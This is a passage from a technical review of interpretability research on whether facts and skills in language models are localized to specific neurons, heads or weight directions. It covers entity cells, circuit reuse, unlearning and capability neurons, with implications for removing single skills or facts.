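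This result may be compatible with the overlap of 37.3%, although it looks much worse, because a fact with a stable core of neurons can still get a very low consistency score. Suppose that every wording of a fact uses the same five core neurons plus ten that no other wording uses. Any two wordings then share a third of their neurons. The consistency score is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 with two wordings but 5 ÷ 105, or about 0.05, with ten, because each new wording adds ten neurons to the denominator and none to the numerator.

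Chen and colleagues' erasure experiment is harder to explain away. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, they located the neurons for one wording and set the corresponding weights to zero. The success score was 0.34 for that wording and 0.04 for the others. For the consistent facts, the score on other wordings was 0.30. Erasing the neurons for *every* wording of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated questions intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

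Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that the attention heads select which neurons the model uses for a given query. They call this query localization. Alternatively, the methods may miss some of the important neurons. Erasure scored only 0.34 even on the wording that Chen and colleagues had used to locate the neurons, so the model could often answer without them.

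### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, got more compact results by looking for something slightly different. Instead of rewording one fact, they kept the subject fixed and varied what the prompt said about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each prompt, they recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed it in standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, and then ranked the neurons by

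stability = (mean activation)² ÷ standard deviation across prompts

A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but 20 if its standard deviation is 5. Neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one subject therefore rank higher. Yona and colleagues call these neurons entity cells.

They did this for 200 well-known people, places and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. The top neuron for "Barack Obama" usually stayed the same when they misspelled the name, and the one for "Paris" stayed the same when they wrote the word in other scripts. After further training had turned the model into an assistant, 190 of the 200 entities still had the same top neuron.

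To test whether the model needs these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and barely changed its score for Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. They then tested whether activating a neuron is enough for recall. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", inserted an average of many entities' vectors at the X, and activated one entity's neuron. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong entity's neuron.

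It's striking that a single neuron can do this, but the interventions are quite strong. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 removes its contribution and then subtracts three times that amount. A model might still work without the neuron but fail when the neuron's contribution is strongly reversed. In the sufficiency test, Yona and colleagues tried several strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this could make the results look better than a single fixed strength would.

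The effect is also much weaker in other model families. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, 40 neurons passed the suppression test, but only five of those 40 passed the sufficiency test. The proportion was higher in OLMo-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where 23 of the 37 neurons that passed the suppression test also passed the sufficiency test.

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, an entity cell doesn't correspond to a single fact. The cell for Paris seems to help the model identify which city the prompt is about, so suppressing it should harm recall of both the river that runs through Paris and the country it is the capital of. Some cells aren't specific to one entity either. In Yona and colleagues' list, Madrid has the same top neuron as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan has the same one as the Empire of Japan. Suppressing an entity cell might be useful for removing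 everything the model recalls about a person, but not for removing one fact and keeping the rest.

### One fact in several formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for components that a model needs for one fact in one question format. Their formats included open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask that selects attention heads and MLP neurons. The mask had to minimize

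loss = necessity loss + sufficiency loss + specificity loss + 10 × sparsity loss

The necessity loss is high if the model can still answer with the selected components ablated. To compute the sufficiency loss, Elhelo and colleagues replaced the subject with a meaningless placeholder and patched in the selected components' normal activations. This loss is high if the patch fails to restore the answer. The specificity loss penalizes effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. The sparsity loss penalizes large sets of components.

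They found such sets for five kinds of fact in three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, ablating a set reduced accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts in that format, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8%. Patching recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy the model had lost because of the placeholder.

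Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five paraphrases, and these sets also worked on two new ones. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in the earlier studies came from locating neurons with one prompt at a time, which leaves no way to average out the noise.

The sets didn't carry over to other formats. Elhelo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes one fact separately for different formats. They found further support in 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could recall a fact in one format should recall it in any other format it had learned to handle. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format combinations they could test. Transfer also depended on direction. Leaving aside true-or-false statements, which the model learned to handle late, 40% to 90% of the facts that the model could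 already produce in its own words carried over to another format. For facts that it could only pick out or judge, the range was 3% to 42%.

These results don't rule out a shared store. The specificity loss discourages the search from selecting anything that the same fact needs in several formats, which would include a shared store. Elhelo and colleagues also barred each new mask from using components that an earlier mask for the same fact had selected, so the sets for different formats couldn't overlap. The model might look up the fact in one place and then use different components to turn it into an answer for each format. Ablating the later components for one format would affect only that format, and patching them could restore the answer. Failures to transfer during training could also mean that the model had stored the fact but hadn't yet learned to extract it in the new format.

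Whichever explanation is right, disabling one way a model retrieves a fact may leave others working. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, Elhelo and colleagues ablated the sets for facts about which country a landmark is in. Accuracy fell by between 20% and 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Ablating the sets for other formats lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first, which suggests that it was using them.

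### Unlearning at the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give evidence for a shared lookup stage. Building on earlier studies, they divide factual recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in fairly early layers add the athlete's sport to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching, an approximation of activation patching that takes less compute, choose components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods favor the extraction stage and leave the stored information intact.

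Guo and colleagues found the lookup stage by training probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the residual stream after each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in one model and between layers 2 and 8 in two others, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. They then trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball, while penalizing any loss of other sports facts or of general text prediction. Each version of the experiment let training change a different set of weights. The table gives accuracy afterwards on the basketball facts, where lower is better, and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where higher is better.

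| Weights that training could change | Basketball facts, original prompt | Basketball facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Components chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

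Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup MLPs worked in both formats, as one would expect if the formats share a lookup stage but the model extracts the answer differently in each.

The advantage over using no localization is much smaller. Training the whole model left 19.6% accuracy on multiple choice, while training only the lookup MLPs left 11.0%, so most of the gap in the table comes from output-based localization doing worse than no localization. The task is also easy because the right answer to every question in the forget set is "basketball", so a model could do well by avoiding that answer, whatever it still represents about the athletes.

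A second experiment avoids this weakness. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. Only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing, but did much worse after edits to the lookup MLPs.

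They then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so any recovery on the second half suggests that the information had survived the edit. The models recovered up to 63% of it after edits based on causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But training the whole model, all the MLPs or even random components was competitive with training the lookup MLPs on this test.

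Guo and colleagues' results qualify Hase and colleagues' conclusion about localization and editing, since they suggest that the usefulness of localization depends on which stage the experimenter locates. But the lookup stage is large. For a set of 16 more varied facts, the MLPs that Guo and colleagues selected contained 1.13 billion parameters. They could narrow an edit to about 6 million weights, still far more than a handful of neurons. The same layers presumably look up many other facts. The edits spared those facts largely because the training penalized forgetting them, much as the sparse-parity networks kept only the skill in their training data.

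In its review of earlier research, *LACUNA* (2026) reports that experiments from 2025 found no causal relation between success in unlearning and targeting the parameters that localization methods select. If so, the better results for the lookup MLPs may not generalize to other ways of choosing parameters, or may have some cause other than finding the right place. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and *LACUNA* points out that checking one localization method against another only measures whether they agree, when both could be wrong. It therefore uses a test model in which the experimenters decide where the information will go before training the model on it, so that they have a right answer to compare with.

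### Which senses of localization apply to facts

The strongest evidence that facts are localized comes from tests of sufficiency. One neuron can often restore recall of facts about an entity in Qwen2.5-7B, and a learned set of components can restore a particular fact in a particular format. Because both tests leave the rest of the network running, they show that a few components can supply the missing information, but not that those components could produce the answer alone.

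Whether a fact needs only a few components depends on whether the fact means just identifying the subject or also retrieving its attributes. In some models, the part that identifies the subject can be a single neuron. The stage that retrieves the subject's attributes takes up whole layers, and nobody has shown how little of it stores a single link, such as the one between Paris and France.

It is hard to find components that are both necessary for a fact and specific to it. Components that a fact needs in every format, such as an entity cell or a lookup layer, tend to serve other facts as well. The learned sets are specific to one fact, but the model needs them for only one format and can partly work around them by reasoning. The composition argument predicts a similar problem for skills, in which the most important parts are shared.

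Consistency is the weakest of the five. When the wording changes, single-prompt methods find only some of the same neurons. Sets trained on several paraphrases carry over to new wordings, but there is little evidence that any set specific to one fact also works across formats. If an experimenter finds the same components on thousands of addition problems in one format, the fair comparison is with a fact across paraphrases in one format, not across every way of asking about it.

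## Evidence that different skills share the same parts

Toy networks show that skills *can* share primitives, as the composition argument assumes, but they don't show how much skills in a language model do. Studies of trained models have found several kinds of sharing, each with different consequences for removing one skill. If two skills share components, ablating those components should harm both. If they only follow similar algorithms, each may have its own copy of every step, and an experimenter could remove one copy and leave the other intact. If the model learned both skills from the same documents, leaving those documents out of training might weaken both, even if the skills use separate components.

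### Two tasks with nearly the same circuit

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 384 attention heads. In indirect object identification, the prompt states that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school, then ends with the unfinished sentence "Robert gave a ring to", which the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colored-objects task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the color of the pencil.

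They found the circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a head's altered output reaches only chosen later components. This separates the head's direct effect on those components from its effects through the rest of the network. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits, then found the heads that affect those heads, and continued backwards.

In the indirect-object circuit, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, and inhibition heads pass this signal on to mover heads. Mover heads copy the token they attend to into the prediction, and the signal makes them attend to "Matthew" instead of "Robert". In the colored-objects circuit, some heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, content-gatherer heads bring information about the requested object to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy the object's color into the prediction.

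The two circuits contained 32 important heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two. The indirect-object circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the probability of the token it attends to. The colored-objects circuit had three content gatherer heads instead.

A head could appear in both circuits and do something different in each, so Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the heads worked together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active on this task, but they didn't single out the wrong colors. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

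They had to know the right answer to do this, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. It is still useful evidence of a shared circuit because the mover heads, which come later in the circuit, then attended less to the wrong colors, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the indirect-object task. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. Adjusting only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%, but that is weaker evidence of a shared circuit, because this head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to.

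These two tasks therefore share both components and part of an algorithm, so ablating the mover heads would be a poor way to remove only one skill. The inhibition heads are a better target for removing only the indirect-object skill, because the colored-objects task doesn't benefit from them. Patching them improved the model's preference for the right color slightly. But Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model uses inhibition whenever it has to choose among several options in a prompt, in which case removing these heads would also harm other tasks.

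Some tasks share far fewer components. In the greater-than task, the model is given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. In GPT-2 Small, Merullo and colleagues found essentially no overlap between the circuit for this task and the indirect-object circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, three of the 18 greater-than components (17%) also belonged to the indirect-object circuit, and four (22%) to the colored-objects circuit. These percentages divide by the size of the greater-than circuit alone, whereas the 78% divides by the number of components in either circuit. Calculated the second way, the 17% would be about 7%.

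Recalling a fact falls in between. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", four of the 16 components in the circuit (25%), all of them mover heads, were also used in both main tasks. The rest were mostly MLPs, which is consistent with recall having a lookup stage and an extraction stage. Facts therefore also depend on general-purpose parts, so sharing a mover head doesn't make a skill harder to separate than a fact.

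Merullo and colleagues chose the colored-objects task because it seemed to call for a strategy similar to the other task's, so the 78% overlap is probably well above that of a typical pair of tasks. They also warn that nobody has a precise criterion for when a component belongs to a circuit, which makes any single number for overlap somewhat arbitrary. In the two main tasks they searched only attention heads, so they could not have found shared MLPs.

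The overlap also shrank in larger models. When Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output, the two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. One explanation is that a larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so different tasks can use different heads. That would make skills easier to separate in larger models, even if the tasks follow the same algorithm. But top-ten lists can miss shared heads. In GPT-2 XL, five of the ten indirect-object heads did the same kind of work in the colored-objects task without ranking in its top ten.

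### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A component shared by two tasks' circuits is weak evidence of a specific link between those tasks if nearly every task needs that component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared related and unrelated tasks. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colors, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The study used five models, each with two to four billion parameters.

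For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

When circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 under one attribution method, where 1 means identical. Two random sets of 10% of the components would have an overlap of about 0.05. Even addition and the science questions shared many components. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. A second attribution method gave a gap of 5.4 points.

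When the circuits were made of neurons, those of different tasks had almost no overlap, except for the two sets of science questions. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy more than ablating another task's neurons did, by 29.4 points under the first method and 26.8 points under the second.

The size of the components explains much of this difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs, half of the model's total. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same MLP without sharing any neurons. One of the other three components was a head that attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, so it may be one of the universal heads that the model needs for coherent answers in general. Li and Subramani conclude that shared components needn't reflect a shared algorithm, though earlier studies had often interpreted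 them that way.

However, the neuron results may understate how much the tasks share. The important neurons varied a lot even between examples of one task, so a low overlap between two tasks doesn't show that each has its own stable set. The choice of attribution method also mattered a lot. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one method found for different tasks.

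Addition was much easier to separate than the other five tasks. Li and Subramani compared stricter circuits, which contained only components that they had selected for every example, and ablated the shared and unshared parts separately. For the other five tasks, the shared part mattered most, and ablating the components that belonged to only one task of a pair harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Ablating the components that belonged only to addition removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks, which is still substantial damage.

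By contrast, *Weight Patching* (2026) found that very few of the most important heads or neurons served all or most of the six kinds of instruction-following task it studied. It tested three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. All six tasks followed the same general sequence of stages, so they seem to use a similar algorithm with separate parts. If so, it would be possible to remove one kind of instruction following and keep the others. But the comparison again covers only top-ranked components, so it could miss heads that matter moderately for every task.

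Such lists can also differ when tasks share an important part. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) is about contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to reuse tokens or patterns from its prompt. Searches for the responsible heads returned a different set for each relation, such as a country and its capital, but the sets shared a common core, and interventions on this core worked across different families of relations. Someone who compared only the lists could easily conclude that each relation had its own heads. It is safer to test whether ablating the heads found for one task affects the other.

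Chance can cause the opposite error by making separate skills look shared. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares lying with telling users what they want to hear, guards against this by limiting how many heads it compares. For a model with *N* heads, it takes the √*N* most important ones for each task, so two random sets would share about one head. In Llama 3.1 8B, each set would contain 32 heads. The method found shared heads, but in the largest models they were sufficient for the behavior without being uniquely necessary, so ablating them may leave both behaviors intact if the model has backups.

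A shared head may do different things in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the task changes both which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components. It also cites Han and colleagues, who found earlier in 2026 that tasks in the same cognitive domain, such as language or social reasoning, share more neurons than tasks in different domains. If so, an ablation that targets one skill is most likely to damage the skills closest to it.

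### Reusable steps in written reasoning

Recent models often write out long solutions before answering, and these solutions contain recognizable steps, such as checking a result. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for primitives in these steps. They used four kinds of problem: finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the traveling salesperson problem), finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), competition mathematics (AIME), and finding a path through a network of rooms. Most of their experiments used Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. They worked as follows:

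1. They ran written solutions through Phi-4 and saved the residual stream at layer 17 for every token.
2. They sorted these vectors into 50 clusters, so that similar vectors ended up together.
3. They labeled each cluster by reading the text around its tokens. One cluster was active where a solution picked out the nearest city, for example, and another where it compared or verified routes.
4. They averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over all the tokens in a cluster. They call the result a primitive vector, *v*.
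5. They added this vector to the residual stream while the model solved a new problem, and checked whether the step became more common.

The last stage is a simple addition, in which *α* sets the strength:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

On traveling salesperson problems, adding the "nearest neighbor" vector increased the proportion of routes that always go to the nearest city by up to 56%. Adding the vector for generating routes increased the number of different routes by up to 144%. These figures are the best from several layers and strengths. When Lippl and colleagues used one layer and one strength for every vector, the vectors for generating routes, computing distances and giving a final answer still had large effects, but the nearest-neighbor vector had almost none.

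The vectors also interfered with other steps. At the setting that worked best for computing distances, the model stopped proposing valid routes. The vector that increased comparisons may have worked partly by promoting certain words, since a substitute that Lippl and colleagues built from the 100 tokens it promoted most had an even stronger effect.

The most convincing evidence of transfer between tasks comes from two very simple operations: naming the first node of a path and naming the last. Lippl and colleagues extracted a vector for each operation from exercises in doing just that. They then gave Phi-4 a traveling salesperson problem and injected one of the vectors right after the model had written down a route. The "first node" vector made it mention the first city more often, and the "last node" vector made it mention the last city more often. Neither vector increased mentions of the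 other city. Since each vector kept its specific effect in a very different task, the later layers probably process these vectors similarly in both tasks.

The transfer from competition mathematics to salesperson problems is harder to interpret. Lippl and colleagues injected vectors for solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning, all taken from the mathematics solutions. All four vectors increased the number of different routes and the proportion of nearest-neighbor routes, which the researchers take as evidence that primitives transfer between tasks. But the four vectors had nearly the same effect, and solving an equation has no obvious connection with visiting the nearest city, so the vectors may just make the model reason more thoroughly in general.

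Adding the vectors for two operations sometimes combined the operations. One task required the model to find the last node of each path and choose the one with the higher reward. Llama 3 8B could do this after seeing a few examples, but not without them. When Lippl and colleagues injected the sum of the vectors for the two operations, the model did almost as well without examples as it had with them. This failed in some other models.

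*AlgoTrace* therefore provides evidence that different tasks use similar algorithms, and that some directions in the residual stream have the same meaning across tasks. It can't show that the tasks use the same attention heads, because every vector comes from the same 35 heads. Lippl and colleagues chose those heads in advance for their role in six simple exercises, such as giving antonyms and translating from English to French.

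If several skills use the same direction, blocking it should impair all of them. Subtracting the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to compute distances. An experimenter would also have to test other tasks that involve the same operation to find out whether subtracting the vector can impair one skill without impairing the others.

### Learning from the same documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines the training data instead of the components. It estimates how much each of five million documents influenced a model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were factual, such as which mountain is the tallest, and half required mathematical reasoning. The models were two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

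The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from gradients:

influence = −(gradient of the answer's log-probability)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ (gradient of the document's loss)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. Roughly, the formula estimates how training on the document moved the weights and how much more likely that movement made the answer. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 1.

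Every question has a list of five million scores, and Ruis and colleagues measured how each pair of lists correlated. The smaller model solved two-step sums and found the slope between two points, and the larger one found slopes and solved linear equations. Questions that required the same procedure usually had positively correlated scores. Most pairs of factual questions and most pairs that required different procedures did not.

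This is evidence of sharing within a skill, not between skills, so it supports the footprint argument more than the composition argument. The lack of correlation between sums and slopes is notable because finding a slope involves subtraction, as do some of the sums. If both relied heavily on one learned subtraction procedure, the documents that taught it should help with both. But the scores cover the whole written solution, and subtraction may account for only a small part of it.

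A question enters the formula only through its gradient, so two questions have similar scores if similar changes to the weights would help with both. The correlations therefore suggest that problems of the same type depend on similar directions in weight space, while different facts, and different types of problem, mostly don't. But Ruis and colleagues included only MLP weights, so their method couldn't detect shared attention heads such as the mover heads.

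They also checked what the influential documents contained. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For the reasoning questions, the models drew instead on documents that demonstrate a procedure. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics that shows how to calculate a slope.

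Different procedures may have benefited from the same type of document, even though they didn't generally rely on the same individual documents. Code was overrepresented among the influential documents for the reasoning questions. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes many about programming, appeared near the top of the influence ranking about ten times as often as expected by chance.

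Some of the correlation could arise simply because slope problems all look alike. Ruis and colleagues tested this with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation, though they concede that formatting contributes a little. Reasoning could also depend on rare documents that were missing from their sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the steps and those answers weren't influential.

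If these findings are right, preventing a model from learning a skill requires different data filtering than preventing it from learning a fact. Removing documents that contain the answers would do little to prevent the skill, because the model learns the procedure from worked examples with other numbers. And if some of those examples are ordinary code, removing them could weaken other skills.

### Arithmetic and memorized text

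*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated weight directions that a model uses for many texts from those it uses for only a few, without choosing a task in advance.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. For a passage the model has memorized, the curvature is often very high in a few directions, because a small change there ruins the recitation. But each passage depends on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction's curvature is only 0.01, while the second's is 1. Low average curvature in a direction therefore suggests that few texts depend on it.

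Merullo and colleagues broke up each MLP weight matrix *W* they edited into a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*j*</sub>ᵀ

Each *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is one of the main directions in which the matrix's inputs vary, each *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of the main directions of the gradients at its output, and *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of the connection between them. Multiplying the strength of the input direction by the strength of the gradient direction gives an estimate of the average curvature for that piece. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B and tested what the model could still do.

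| Type of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit impaired arithmetic as well as recall of memorized text and facts, with a larger effect on arithmetic than on facts. It hardly affected logical reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. On a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

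This suggests that calculation depends on weight directions that logical reasoning mostly doesn't use. Li and Subramani's results are consistent with this, since addition was the only one of their tasks that had mostly its own components. The word problem also shows how skills can overlap in only one part. It required both general reasoning and calculation, and damaging the calculation was enough to make the answer wrong.

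Merullo and colleagues say that the low-curvature directions could also contain a precise calculating mechanism that few texts use, so we can't conclude that the model simply memorized its sums. Arithmetic may also be less tolerant of damage, because a slight error changes the answer completely. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model's activations lined up with the low-curvature directions more strongly on simple sums than on ordinary text. This suggests that arithmetic makes more use of those directions.

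The edit harmed factual recall as well as arithmetic, especially recall of rare facts. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities changed by only a few points. Arithmetic and rare facts may use different low-curvature directions that the edit happened to delete together. Testing this would require deleting smaller groups of these directions and checking whether any group affects arithmetic but not facts.

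## Whether skills leave a more consistent footprint

The footprint argument is about consistency across examples of one skill, so overlap between tasks doesn't settle it. Huang and colleagues make the strongest direct claim in its favor, that capabilities can be localized but single facts can't. They found very consistent neurons for several datasets. But they measured facts and skills differently, and their results suggest that many of the neurons aren't specific to one skill.

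### Capability neurons

Huang and colleagues adapted the attribution score for knowledge neurons to whole datasets. For a mathematics problem with a written solution, they score every MLP neuron for its contribution to the probability of the solution's first token. They then add that token to the prompt, score the neurons for the second token, and continue to the end of the solution. A neuron's final score is an average of averages:

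score = average over problems of (average over answer tokens of the neuron's contribution)

A neuron counts as a capability neuron if its score is far from the mean for all neurons:

|score − mean score| > 6 × spread of the scores

They call the spread the variance but probably mean the standard deviation, since a variance isn't in the same units as the scores. The rule uses the absolute difference, so it also selects neurons that strongly lower the probability of the right tokens.

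If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of six standard deviations would select none of the roughly 352,000 MLP neurons in Llama2-7B. On GSM8K, a set of elementary math word problems, the threshold selected 0.14% of them, or about 490, so a small group of neurons does have scores far from the rest.

To measure consistency, Huang and colleagues split each dataset into two halves, located neurons using each half separately, and calculated the share of neurons found with one half that were also found with the other. Besides GSM8K, they used a second mathematics dataset (MetaMath), code snippets (Code25K), texts labeled by emotion (Emotion) and film reviews (IMDb).

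| Dataset | Overlap between halves, Llama2-7B | Share of MLP neurons | Overlap between halves, GPT-J | Share of MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4% | 0.14% | 95.7% | 0.28% |
| MetaMath | 94.3% | 0.14% | 83.6% | 0.27% |
| Code25K | 90.1% | 0.11% | 91.3% | 0.11% |
| Emotion | 97.9% | 0.19% | 87.6% | 0.19% |
| IMDb | 95.8% | 0.19% | 98.3% | 0.26% |

Two random sets, each containing 0.14% of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.14%, so chance can't explain any of these figures. But Huang and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so their results can't show whether neurons are the best unit for localizing a skill. Bair and colleagues argue that capabilities are localized to small sets of attention heads rather than to individual neurons.

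They also tested whether training the located neurons is a good way to teach the model a task. They fine-tuned only the located neurons, an equal number of random neurons, or everything except the located neurons, which they set to zero. The table shows accuracy for Llama2-7B.

| What they fine-tuned | GSM8K, 1 pass through the data | GSM8K, 10 passes | Emotion, 10 passes | Code25K, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
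| Random neurons (0.15%) | 0.0% | 5.3% | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| Located neurons (0.15%) | 24.5% | 25.8% | 44.9% | 55.7% |
| Everything else, with the located neurons at zero | 25.4% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 46.5% |

Training the located neurons taught the model much faster than training random ones. But the model learned GSM8K about equally well without training them, so they aren't necessary for acquiring the skill. In GPT-J, with a lower threshold that selects more neurons, training everything else scored higher on GSM8K (32.0%) than training the located neurons (27.4%).

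### Averages and single prompts

Huang and colleagues compare the 96.4% overlap for capability neurons in Llama2-7B with the 37.3% overlap they found in GPT-J when they reworded single facts. The difference in models matters little, since the GSM8K figure for GPT-J is 95.7%. The main problem is that the comparison changes both the kind of content and the sample size. Each half of GSM8K contains about 800 problems, while each localization of a fact used one prompt.

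Averaging alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that the neuron scores from any two single prompts have a correlation of *r*, and that whatever is peculiar to one prompt is independent of what is peculiar to another. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be, gives the correlation between two averages over *n* prompts each:

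correlation between averages = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose the correlation *r* is 0.4 between the footprints of two wordings of a fact, but only 0.05 between those of two mathematics problems. Comparing single prompts gives 0.40 for the fact. Comparing the average footprint of 800 problems with that of another 800 gives 40 ÷ 40.95, or about 0.98, for the skill. The skill then looks more than twice as consistent, although the footprints of its individual examples are much less alike. Averaging should also raise overlap, which is a different measure from correlation.

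Huang and colleagues' own data show this effect. The overlap between the halves rose as they added examples and leveled off only with larger samples. This happened in all three models for mathematics, emotion and code.

The two measurements also differ in answer length and number of neurons. The answer to a factual question is usually a word or two, whereas a GSM8K solution runs to several sentences, so each GSM8K problem's score is already an average over many tokens. The neuron counts are about 15 per fact in GPT-J and roughly 1,300 for GSM8K.

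The following table shows what is missing from the comparison in GPT-J.

| | One prompt against one prompt | Hundreds of prompts against hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 37.3% (two wordings of one fact) | No figure |
| Skills | No figure | 95.7% (two halves of GSM8K) |

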